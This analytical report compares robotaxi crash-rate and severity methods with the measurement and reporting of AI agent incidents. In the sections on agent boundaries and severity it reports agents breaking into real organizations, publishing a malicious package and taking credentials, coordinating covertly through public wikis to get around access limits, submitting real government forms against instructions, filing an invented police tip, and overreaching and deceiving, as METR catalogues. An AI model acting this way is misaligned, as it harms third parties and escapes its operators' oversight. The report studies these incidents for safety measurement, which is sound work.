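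The differences between the cities' crash rates are probably smaller than they look. Jang divided the study period's miles by each city's share of all Waymo's miles up to December 2025, which is only right if every city grew at the same pace. Waymo's totals for June 2026 show that they did not. Subtracting the December totals from the June totals gives Phoenix about 26% of the four cities' miles in the first half of 2026, compared with the 40% Jang assumed, and Austin 11%, compared with 6%. With these newer shares, the crash rates would range from 4.5 in Phoenix to 7.0 in San Francisco, instead of from 2.9 in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. The true shares for the study period probably lie between the two estimates.

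A new city has no miles, so its weight is zero and the formula returns the four-city average. Jang tries to improve on this by relying more on cities that resemble the new one. Jang describes 5,239 small map cells across seven cities by their roads, land use, population and history of human crashes. A neural network learns to place cells with similar human crash rates close together, and averaging the cells gives a similarity score for each pair of cities. Boston resembles San Francisco most (0.87 out of 1), while Denver resembles Austin (0.76) and Phoenix (0.74). The forecast for Boston therefore relies more on San Francisco's record, and the more alike the two cities are, the narrower its range.

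| New city | Forecast crashes per million miles (median) | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

These medians can't be right as forecasts for the same cars, because they are several times lower than the average of 5.59 and lower than the rate in any of the four cities that supplied the data. The likely cause is that the paper's formula for a new city leaves out the term for the software version. Jang estimates that term at 1.81 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about six, for the version that accounts for about 99% of the records. Multiplying the medians by six gives roughly 4 to 7 crashes per million miles, in line with the existing cities. The error would matter to an insurer, because Jang's worked example treats three crashes in a new city's first million miles as bad news, although that would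 be better than Waymo's average.

Jang also tested the models by hiding one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. A model with a single rate for all cities scored −133 on a measure where closer to zero is better, compared with about −28 to −30 for models that let cities differ. The abstract presents this as an improvement over "no pooling", though the losing model pooled everything. The test therefore shows that treating all cities as one domain is a mistake, but not that borrowed experience beats a city's own record.

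The similarity scores did not help in this test. The model that used them scored −30.2, slightly worse than the −28.2 of a model that treated all cities as equally alike. Jang's simulations suggest that it would take about twelve cities, rather than the four used here, to detect an advantage reliably, even if the scores do capture the real differences. So the driving evidence supports a wide margin of error for a new domain, but not yet any particular way of narrowing it.

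The paper also counts every reported crash, regardless of fault. Jang puts the rate of liability claims at about 0.43 per million miles, less than a tenth of the crash rate, so an insurer would have to repeat the analysis using claims instead of crashes.

### A domain for general AI systems

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, proposed in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that general AI systems should have operational design domains too. Safety engineers assess risk by listing a system's hazards, then judging how severe and how likely each one is. For a general model the list has no end, because the model has so many possible applications. Khlaaf calls evaluating such a model's risks "intractable" without a defined domain. She draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather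 than aircraft in general.

Her proposal describes a deployment under five headings:

- **Application.** The field of use, such as health, law or finance. A model for several fields needs a separate assessment for each intended use.
- **Users and agents.** The people involved, from those who label training data to end users and human overseers. ("Agents" here means people, not software.)
- **Vector.** The part of the system through which harm can arise, such as the training data, the source code or the interface.
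- **Protected characteristics.** Attributes such as race, age or disability.
- **Assets.** What the organization could lose, such as money, data or computing power.

Assessors choose an application, work through the combinations of the other headings and write down the hazards they find. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on darker skin because its training data underrepresented darker skin. The application is health, the vector is the training data and the characteristic is race. Each hazard gets an index that combines severity and likelihood, in this case "critical" and "probable". The developers then reduce the risk and score the hazard again.

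Khlaaf does not say how to estimate the likelihood, which she calls an open problem. Her scheme organizes the hazards, but their rates would have to come from precursor statistics. She also doubts that failure rates suit software. Worn parts fail at random, whereas a software fault has a definite cause and produces a failure whenever the right conditions arise. If she is right, a program's failure rate mostly measures how often those conditions arise where it is used, and the rate means very little unless that domain is specified. Her argument is weaker for language models, which can respond differently to the same task. Repeated runs of one task do give a meaningful rate, though only for that task.

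The bigger difference is that a car can check its domain while it drives, whereas Khlaaf's headings are for people planning a deployment. A company might approve an assistant for personnel matters but not for legal advice. If an employee asks whether her contract lets her work from abroad, her question is both a personnel matter and a legal one, and no sensor reading can settle whether the assistant may answer it. The company could use a second AI model to sort requests, but that model would have its own limits. Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of their comparison of detectors because a learned detector would itself need an operational design domain.

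Khlaaf wrote before tool-using agents were common, and none of her headings lists the actions a system may take. Later work partly fills this gap. According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of an operational design domain covers any AI-based system. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want regulators to judge risk by an agent's autonomy, deployment context and tools, because the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what an agent built on it can do. Neither the definition nor the proposal gives a general-purpose agent a boundary it could check as it works.

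### Self-driving laboratories

Self-driving laboratories, where an AI system plans chemical or biological experiments and robots carry them out, come closer. The planner writes in language, like an office agent, but the consequences are physical. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes an operational design domain for these laboratories, adapting the concept from the driving standard and defining it mathematically. The state of the laboratory is a list of numbers, including temperatures, pressures, robot positions and stocks of materials. The domain is the set of states that satisfy every constraint, such as a maximum pressure, a zone the robot arm must not enter or a rule about which chemicals may come into contact.

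Before each operation, the laboratory reserves the equipment, simulates the whole operation and compares the result with the constraints. The robots start only after this check, and sensors stop them if the operation departs too far from the simulation. A separate controller also corrects commands during the operation, changing each one only as much as safety requires.

Suppose a reactor must stay below 80 °C. The safety margin is *h* = 80 − *T*, where *T* is the temperature, and the controller may let the margin shrink by at most 10% of its current value per minute. At 75 °C the margin is 5 °C, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.5 °C per minute. If the AI planner sets a heating rate of 2 °C per minute, the controller limits it to 0.5. The permitted rise gets smaller as the temperature approaches 80 °C, so the reactor never crosses the limit. This works because somebody can measure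 the temperature and knows how the reactor responds to heating. A rule about incompatible chemicals is less reliable because it protects only against the combinations somebody has thought to list.

*Safe-SDL* also uses a record of minor events to decide how much autonomy a laboratory gets. Autonomy increases after a run of incident-free operations, typically hundreds, and drops automatically after an incident or a constraint violation. Robotaxi companies similarly remove the safety driver after enough supervised miles. An incident-free run is weak evidence about rare accidents, though. With no incidents in 300 operations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 (the usual 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of trials). The record also gives no evidence about operations outside the domain, such as a new class of reactions.

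### Boundaries made of settings and words

An agent on a company's computers has a boundary too. Its operator decides which accounts and files it can open, describes its task in a prompt, and may run it in a sandbox, as OpenAI does for some of its training and evaluation. This boundary is more precise than a car's in some ways, because a list of ten permitted websites is exact, whereas light rain becomes heavy gradually. An agent is also easier to stop, since a paused program does not block an ambulance as a stopped car can, though it may leave a job half done.

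However, an operator can get the boundary wrong without noticing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its Claude models broke into three organizations because of such a mistake. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner had left the machines online. The models treated the real organizations as part of the exercise. The earliest incidents date from April 2026, and Anthropic found them about three months later, in late July. Neither of the two affected organizations it managed to contact had noticed anything.

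Because the operator's own description of the domain was false, an analyst who counted precursors in those tests to calculate a failure rate for offline agents would have included online ones. A robotaxi company is very unlikely to be wrong for three months about which city some of its cars are in.

The models had some evidence that they had left their domain, and responded differently. In four runs, Opus 4.7 recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 noted that its next step would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. The newest model, which Anthropic had not released, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

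Anthropic rightly says that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. If later tests confirm the pattern, newer models may be getting better at recognizing the edge of their domain and stopping there, as Level 4 cars must. But a car can check its position against a map, while these models had only the prompt, which was wrong.

It is hard to say whether an agent has left its operating domain if nobody has stated the domain's boundary. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents in the UK test how they could and could not use their open internet access, and AISI names this as a possible contributing cause.

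Agents can also find a way past a restriction. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarized a discovery by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues on 4 September. OpenAI had given agents in training supposedly controlled web access, apparently for a research exercise. The agents worked out that they could edit public wikis, and over several weeks they exchanged thousands of messages there to help one another. The restriction was presumably meant to let them read the web without acting on it, but many wikis are open to editing by anyone, so agents that could visit those pages could also publish on them.

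A car's operating domain does not change when the car finds a clever route. An agent's permissions, however, can have consequences that nobody foresaw, and a more capable agent will find more of them. An operator could therefore give a new model the same permissions as the old one and still give it a larger domain. Unless the operator also records what the agents actually reached, this undermines the comparison between versions, which is the most promising use of agent logs.

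All these cases come from tests or training, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its test models did. It also says measures such as checking every path to the internet and live monitoring could have caught its mistake earlier. An operator who kept records from these checks and monitoring could sort runs by the access agents actually had, rather than the access the prompt described.

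### Do narrow deployments restore a domain?

Most of these problems come from open-ended access, which a company can avoid by deploying an agent for one task with a few tools. An agent that matches invoices to orders, with read access to two databases and write access to one, has something close to an operational design domain. Its conditions are fairly uniform, so last month's error rate should help predict next month's.

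Such a deployment would also let analysts apply experience from one deployment to another, as Jang does between cities. A bank that installs an invoice agent could start from the average record of other invoice agents and give more weight to its own record as evidence accumulates. There could be far more such deployments to learn from than the twelve Jang needed. Deciding which of them are alike would be difficult. Jang could describe a city with street maps and census data, but an analyst of agents would need a comparable description of each workplace, including which systems the agent can change and how easily someone can undo its mistakes.

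It is hard to say how many agents are this narrow. UK AISI's *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) notes that little public data exists on where and how companies deploy agents, so it examines tools instead. It covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. The study classes a tool as constrained if the tool gives access to one particular service, such as a ticket shop, and unconstrained if it gives access to a general environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer.

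| | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained | 85.7% | 54.6% |
| Unconstrained | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Tools that only read data | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Tools that act on the outside world | 36.0% | 64.8% |

(The last two rows group the same tools differently and leave out a small group that only helps an agent reason.) Developers mostly build narrow tools, but general tools account for nearly half of downloads. The share of downloads going to tools for acting rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, which Stein attributes to general-purpose tools that let an agent use a browser or a computer.

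The figures are rough. An AI model sorted the tools, and six human experts who checked it agreed with its division into constrained and unconstrained only 72% of the time. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers (the packages that contain the tools). Downloads count installations rather than uses, and the data miss many ready-made connections in chatbots and many tools that run remotely. Software tools account for about 90% of downloads, and Stein thinks the downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out. A bank's invoice agent might not appear in the data at all, so the true share of narrow deployments could be higher.

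It could also be lower, because the study counts individual tools, while agents combine them. An agent with nine narrow tools and a browser still has open-ended access. If an agent had tools from three servers and each was an independent draw from the downloads, the chance that all three were constrained would be 0.546³, or about 16%. Real choices are not independent, so the 16% is only an illustration. Matias and Zhang write that half of the downloaded *agents* operate in unconstrained environments, which the study doesn't show.

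Other evidence suggests that companies are cautious. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% of those who deploy agents restrict them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. This limits how long an agent works alone, not where it works. An agent with a web browser can go almost anywhere in ten steps, while one confined to a single database could run for a thousand steps and stay inside its domain.

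A narrow agent can still cause harm. One of Stein's examples of a constrained tool sends cryptocurrency, and a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. But a narrow deployment keeps conditions steady enough for a failure rate to be meaningful. Operators know every tool each of their agents has, so they could publish separate failure rates for agents with and without an unconstrained tool.

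## Grading severity: crash scales and scales of AI harm

A failure rate gives trivial and disastrous failures equal weight. An invoice agent that pays one supplier twice and an agent that sends a month's payroll to a stranger have each failed once. Precursor analysis needs a scale that distinguishes failures by severity.

### How driving grades a crash

US police grade injuries on the KABCO scale. K means killed and A means a serious injury, which older forms call "incapacitating". B is a minor injury the officer can see, C is a possible injury, such as a complaint of pain, and O is no apparent injury. The officer assigns the letter without a medical examination, so an internal injury can be graded C at first. Analysts usually grade the whole crash by its most severe injury.

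Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police report grades anyone's injury A or K. But it requests police reports only for crashes it reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal. So a crash that Waymo reported as moderate would stay out of the serious count even if the police had graded an injury A.

Airbags inflate when sensors detect a hard enough impact, so deployment marks a crash as violent whether or not anyone is hurt, and it doesn't depend on an officer's judgment. The result does depend on which vehicle's airbags the analyst checks, because the robotaxi's own airbags deployed in only about one in six of the Waymo crashes in which any vehicle's did.

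Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision, directly measures how violent the collision was. If a 1,500 kg car moving at 10 mph runs into the back of a stationary 2,000 kg robotaxi and the two roll on together, conservation of momentum gives them a common speed of 1,500 × 10 ÷ 3,500, or about 4.3 mph. The robotaxi's Delta-V is then 4.3 mph and the car's is 5.7 mph. If the car were moving at 20 mph, both figures would double, and the energy that crushes the vehicles would quadruple.

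Researchers match the Delta-V of past crashes with the injuries that followed to plot the probability of injury at each value. Waymo calls Delta-V one of the most important predictors of injury risk in crashes between vehicles. It estimates Delta-V with a momentum model, using measurements from its cars' sensors, and uses the highest value among the vehicles involved.

In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported to NHTSA, that larger value was below 1 mph. The share ranges from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco. In the example above, the approaching car would have to be moving at less than about 1.75 mph to stay under the limit. Such contacts usually leave only dents and scratches, so a company could cut its crash count by two-fifths without preventing many injuries. The 41% excludes collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, where the car's change in speed is a poor guide to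 the injury. Waymo gives no comparable figure for human drivers because nobody can estimate one with much certainty.

Waymo also sorts its crashes into 11 types and publishes counts for most of them, next to the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Dividing airbag crashes by injury crashes gives a rough ratio of violent to ordinary crashes for each type. (The ratio is rough because some airbag crashes injure nobody and some injuries happen without an airbag deploying.)

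| Crash type | Waymo: injury crashes | Waymo: airbag crashes | Waymo: airbag per 100 injury | Human: injury crashes | Human: airbag crashes | Human: airbag per 100 injury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front-to-rear | 88 | 34 | 39 | 169 | 57 | 34 |
| Intersection | 15 | 12 | 80 | 404 | 241 | 60 |
| Sideways contact | 12 | 3 | 25 | 68 | 23 | 34 |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 54 | 75 |

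Across all crash types, Waymo and human drivers both have about 43 airbag crashes per 100 injury crashes. The match is partly a coincidence, because Waymo corrects the human injury count for unreported crashes but not the human airbag count. Without that correction, the human figure would be about 63.

The comparison between crash types is more reliable. For human drivers, the ratio of airbag crashes to injury crashes is 1.8 times as high at intersections as in front-to-rear collisions, and for Waymo it is 2.1 times as high. The correction for unreported crashes cancels out if police miss the same share of each type. So if Waymo prevented ten front-to-rear injury crashes, an analyst could expect about four fewer airbag crashes, compared with about eight fewer if it prevented ten at intersections. The second estimate rests on only 15 crashes, and both assume that the ratio within a type stays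 constant. An analyst can calculate these estimates only because everyone agrees on what counts as an airbag deployment and as a front-to-rear collision.

### Scales for harm from AI

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has drafted a set of terms for describing AI incidents. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and separates harm that has happened from harm that could have happened.

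| Term | Criterion |
| --- | --- |
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, including a near miss |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | Harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious breach of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
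| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

These categories are broad. Harm to health includes psychological harm, and harm to property includes an organization's financial losses and damage to its reputation. Except when someone dies, the line between an incident and a serious incident depends mostly on the word "serious", which Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define. Two countries could therefore grade the same data leak differently and calculate different ratios of severe to minor events from identical records. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD post about the definitions, notes that financial loss and the number of people affected can be quantified, while reputational and psychological harm are harder to measure.

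The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* is a finer scale. A language model reads the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and rates each incident on five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. It gives separate ratings for 13 kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy, psychological harm and "epistemic" harm (damage to people's knowledge or beliefs). The lowest level also covers incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so a near miss and an irrelevant event get the same grade, which is a problem for anyone studying precursors.

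The tracker extends a ten-category scale from *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), which builds on an earlier taxonomy from the research center CSET. Mylius does not claim that levels are equivalent across categories, so a level 3 privacy breach is not necessarily as bad as a level 3 financial loss. An analyst could still calculate the ratio of severe to minor events within each category, much as with crash types. Unlike crash types, though, these categories group incidents by what was damaged rather than how they happened. The same kind of mistake, such as an agent opening the wrong folder, could cause a privacy breach in one case and a financial loss in another.

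The ratings also contain errors. Mylius's early spot checks suggest that a human would have rated about 20% of incidents one or two levels differently, with disagreements more common in categories that depend on how the reports describe the harm. The tracker's operators now say that their model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they had not yet published their forthcoming article on this.

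Even a small error rate matters when severe events are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incidents are severe. If the model wrongly rates 1% of the other 990 as severe and misses 2 of the 10, it labels about 18 incidents severe, and the ratio of severe to minor events looks almost twice as high as it is.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, grades incidents by what the agent did rather than the damage it caused. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Each case gets one grade for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and another for deception, meaning the steps it took to hide this. Both grades have four tiers, defined by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and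 in the top tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down.

Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent's steps could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs. The sample is far from random because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and took most of the rest from company documents.

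Anthropic ranked its summer break-ins in a similar way. It was most concerned about the case in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a malicious software package, and it considered the model's reasoning and recklessness.

### A test on ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether graded scales pick out the cases that matter. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, they built a procedure for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, sorting each into "escalate", "alert" (share information) or "discard". An incident is escalated if it reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale in at least one category of harm and spreads across borders. It is escalated immediately, whatever the harm, if it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or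 loss of developer control. Near misses can be classed as alerts.

When applied to ten incidents, the procedure worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-backed espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. It worked badly for manipulation and psychological harm. In one case, xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 sexualized images per hour at its peak without the consent of the people shown. In another, OpenAI estimated that some 500,000 people a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, because the level descriptions don't adequately cover distress, dependence or loss of dignity. The scale also has no rule for adding up several level 3 harms.

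Both cases still ended as "escalate" after the assessors grouped many small events into one and judged the total severe. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the scores of 3, and ten incidents are too few to show how often such conflicts arise. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

The case closest to a general-purpose agent going wrong received only an alert. A coding agent researched a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, then attacked him in public. Gomez and colleagues filed this under loss of control, but they do not list loss of control among the gaps in the severity scale. The alert still suggests a problem, because "loss of developer control" is supposed to trigger immediate escalation, and an agent that attacks a volunteer without being told to seems a plausible example.

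### Twenty visa applications

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken further unintended actions during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. The department counted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a spokesman said all of them were incomplete, so the department processed none. Anthropic described the impact of the cases it had found as minimal.

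PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not name the agency that received the practice form, so the link to the visa applications is inferred from two accounts taken together. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese report that cites the *Washington Post*, adds that an agent submitted a federal form despite instructions not to.

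Applying the published criteria to these accounts gives the following grades.

| Scale | Probable grade | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KABCO, Delta-V | Undefined | Nothing, since there was no collision |
| OECD | Hazard | "Incident" if wasted staff time counts as harm; no grade if incomplete forms could not plausibly cause any |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Negligible in all 13 categories | A rating error of one or two levels |
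| Gomez and colleagues | Alert, as a near miss | "Escalate" if the model's departure from the practice site counts as loss of developer control |
| METR, overreach | Above the lowest of four tiers | Whether the model knew that the form was real and that it should not submit it |
| METR, deception | Lowest tier | Evidence that the model hid what it had done |

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a further category, the "control incident". An agent causes one when it takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or its operator's limits on the task, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit this description. If an official decided that they were not "significant", they might still be a control near-miss, an event that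 created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. As Hoefer describes it, the guidance does not grade severity within either category.

The same 20 forms are negligible on one scale and could call for an international response on another. Much of the disagreement is reasonable, because the MIT tracker grades damage, METR grades conduct and the federal category depends on whether the agent crossed a boundary. But it means an analyst can't calculate a single ratio of severe to minor events. The number of events is also unclear, because the OECD's definition allows a series of events to count as one incident. The 20 forms could therefore be one hazard or 20. The nearest equivalent in driving is a pile-up, where Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that was hit.

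### Energy, targets and interveners

The energy of a crash sets the scale of the damage, but seat belts, age and how quickly an ambulance arrives also affect who survives, and a pedestrian fares much worse than a driver at the same speed. Researchers can measure how these other factors vary over thousands of crashes. A collision is over in a fraction of a second, too fast for a bystander to stop it halfway.

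An agent's action has no equivalent of the energy in a crash. Submitting a web form takes about the same keystrokes and network traffic whether the form is a practice copy, a visa application or an order to transfer money. The target determines most of the harm. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published, for example, was online for about an hour and reached 15 real systems, according to Fortune (2026). One of them was a security company's malware scanner, through which the model obtained that company's credentials. If nobody had installed the package in that hour, the same action would have harmed no one.

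Severity also depends heavily on how people and systems outside the agent and its operator respond. In July 2026, a Claude model came across a website that collected tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted an invented sighting of someone who matched the description. The site's spam filter caught the message before any detective read it, PJ Media reports. The State Department did not process the visa forms because they were incomplete, and in the UK test a maintainer refused the agent's malicious code.

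The ratio of severe to minor events can therefore change while the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent submits 1,000 mistaken forms, 1% of them to places where a false form could do serious damage. If the recipients catch 95% of these, the expected number of serious harms is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5. If they replace their clerks with software that catches only 80%, the expected number rises to 2. The ratio quadruples, and no test of the agent would reveal the change.

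For some agents, a measured scale is still possible. An invoice agent's mistakes can be measured in euros, and a database agent's in records deleted and hours until someone restores them. EU financial regulators already grade computer failures by such quantities, including the share of customers affected and the duration. A company could plot its invoice errors by size and estimate how often a very large one should occur, provided the agent's payment limit and the checks on it stayed the same. Measuring severity is hardest for an agent with a browser, because the kinds of harm it can cause have no common unit.

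METR's grades avoid the problem of the target because an operator can read an agent's conduct from its logs. Overreach resembles Delta-V in that respect. But Delta-V became useful only after researchers had matched it with injuries in many crashes. Nobody has yet matched overreach with harm in the same way, so it is unknown how much more harm a third-tier action causes on average than a second-tier one.

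### Actual and potential severity

If actual harm depends so much on luck, analysts could grade the harm that might have happened. The OECD's two hazard categories do this, and Gomez and colleagues apply the idea to a database that Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, had left exposed. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual severity was 2 to 3 out of 5, but Gomez and colleagues estimate that it would have been 4 to 5 if an attacker had exploited the flaw.

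Developers of automated vehicles use simulation to grade potential severity. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can replay the recorded scene with the automated system left in control and see whether a collision follows. If it does, the simulation gives a Delta-V, and the injury curve converts that into a probability of harm. The engineers have to assume how other road users would have reacted, and a different assumption can change the result from a collision to a miss. But the replay covers only a few seconds, and the physics of braking is well known.

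Replaying an agent's mistake to estimate its potential harm would require predicting how institutions would respond. For a false police tip, an analyst must guess whether a detective would have believed an anonymous message with no contact details, whom he might have questioned and how a court would have treated it. The estimate also depends on how many safeguards the analyst removes from the replay. If the analyst removes them all, a false tip could put an innocent person in prison and almost any mistake could be a catastrophe. Most events would then rank near the top of the scale, so it would be useless for separating minor events from severe ones.

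Graders can limit the guessing by assuming that only the safeguard that stopped the event was missing. Without the spam filter, a detective would probably have read a vague tip and perhaps wasted an afternoon on it. If incomplete forms had not been rejected, the visa applications would have reached a consular officer, who would have had no real applicant to interview. In the UK test, if the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it might have reached everyone who used the project. Under this rule, the third case is much more severe than the other two, although the actual harm was slight in all three. The rule would understate the severity of cases in which one weakness defeats several safeguards together.

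Agents have an advantage over cars here, because an operator can copy the agent, rebuild the scene and run it hundreds of times. Anthropic could set up a replica of the visa site that accepts incomplete forms and record how often the model submits one, and what it does next. That would replace part of the guess with a measured frequency. The replica would have to be convincing, though, because a model may behave differently when the scene looks simulated. It also couldn't show what a real consular officer would do with the form.

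Potential grades should therefore supplement actual ones. A scale of potential harm is better for comparing two versions of an agent because it removes the luck of who installed a package. But it can't confirm that minor events predict severe ones, because the severe events on it are estimates. Driving researchers can check their injury curves against hospital and police records. The equivalent for agents would be a record of actual losses, including small ones that people currently have little reason to write down.

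## How completely incidents are reported

Small losses are recorded only if someone notices them and has a reason to report them. In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, legally requires the vehicle makers, developers of driving automation and fleet operators it names to report crashes. The requirement applies if the automation was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended, so a company cannot omit a crash because the system handed over control just before it.

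The deadline depends on severity:

- **Within five days** of hearing about the crash, if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or any airbag inflates. For automated driving systems, a tow also counts.
- **By the 15th of the next month**, for an automated driving system's other crashes with property damage. If the damage is likely to be $1,000 or less, the company reports only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

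If a robotaxi scrapes a bollard and the repair costs $200, the company must report it, but if another car rolls into the robotaxi at a red light and does $200 of damage, the company does not have to. The company must report an alleged crash even before it has verified the facts, and failing to report can cost up to $27,874 per day.

Before NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order in 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system, the worst ones within a day, and file a statement in any month when they had nothing to report. NHTSA cut these duties to reduce paperwork, according to its *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). The agency received 14 public comments on extending the order, many of which proposed changes, and decided in May 2026 to keep it unchanged.

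The amendment makes trends harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues found that the incident rate fell from 2024, when the old rule applied, to 2025, when the new one applied for about half the year. Some of the decline may therefore come from crashes that companies no longer had to report. A month without reports is also ambiguous now, because the company may have had no crashes or may have failed to file.

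Most of each report is public, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative. An analyst needs the first two to sort crashes by release and by operating conditions. According to NHTSA, companies also sometimes misclassified driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. The order covers only physical impacts, so a robotaxi that brakes just in time to avoid a cyclist does not appear in the data.

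### Contacts that human drivers never report

A robotaxi's cameras and motion sensors record bumps that its passengers may not feel. Its operator has staff who review these recordings, and it is legally required to report the result. A human driver who taps the car in front in a queue usually checks the bumper and drives on without reporting it. This difference helps explain why 41% of Waymo's reported collisions have a Delta-V (change in velocity) below 1 mph.

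NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property do not appear in police records. If human drivers have 100 injury crashes and 1,000 property-damage crashes, police records will contain about 68 and 400, respectively. The recorded ratio of injury crashes to property-damage crashes will then be 0.17, when the true ratio is 0.10.

The recorded ratio of severe to minor events is *r × (p_s ÷ p_m)*, where *r* is the true ratio and *p_s* and *p_m* are the shares of severe and minor events that people report. With 68% of injury crashes and 40% of minor crashes reported to police, the recorded ratio is 1.7 times the true one. An analyst who multiplied a robotaxi fleet's nearly complete count of minor crashes by the ratio from police records would therefore predict 70% too many injury crashes, even if the fleet's true ratio matched that of human drivers.

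Reporting is also less complete for cars with driver assistance, which steer and brake while a person supervises. Manufacturers don't operate these cars, so they often depend on data sent by the car or a complaint from the owner to learn of an incident. A company that sells an AI agent is in a similar position when the agent runs in a customer's systems. The company may have a log of every command, but only the customer would know if the agent overwrote the wrong spreadsheet.

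### Reporting thresholds for AI

The European Union's AI Act requires companies, including the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, to report "serious incidents". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Harm must have occurred, so near misses do not count. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) call the definition somewhat ambiguous but approve of letting companies file a first report quickly and add details later.

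California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarizes its reporting rules. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers:

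- unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert safety controls

Only the last of these can happen without anyone coming to harm, so it is the law's only opening for precursors.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has no enforcement record yet. In 2025, when it was still a bill, Wei and Heim described it as creating a duty to report "safety incidents" to the state's attorney general. That duty did not cover violations of rights.

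The US guidance of 16 October 2026 has the lowest threshold, but it is voluntary. It defines two kinds of event, the "SI control incident" and the "SI control near-miss", where SI stands for super intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the agencies ask companies to meet their legal duties first and then share both kinds of event with NIST and the National Security Agency. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that deploy agents can use it too.

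| Rule | Status | Threshold | Are minor events included? |
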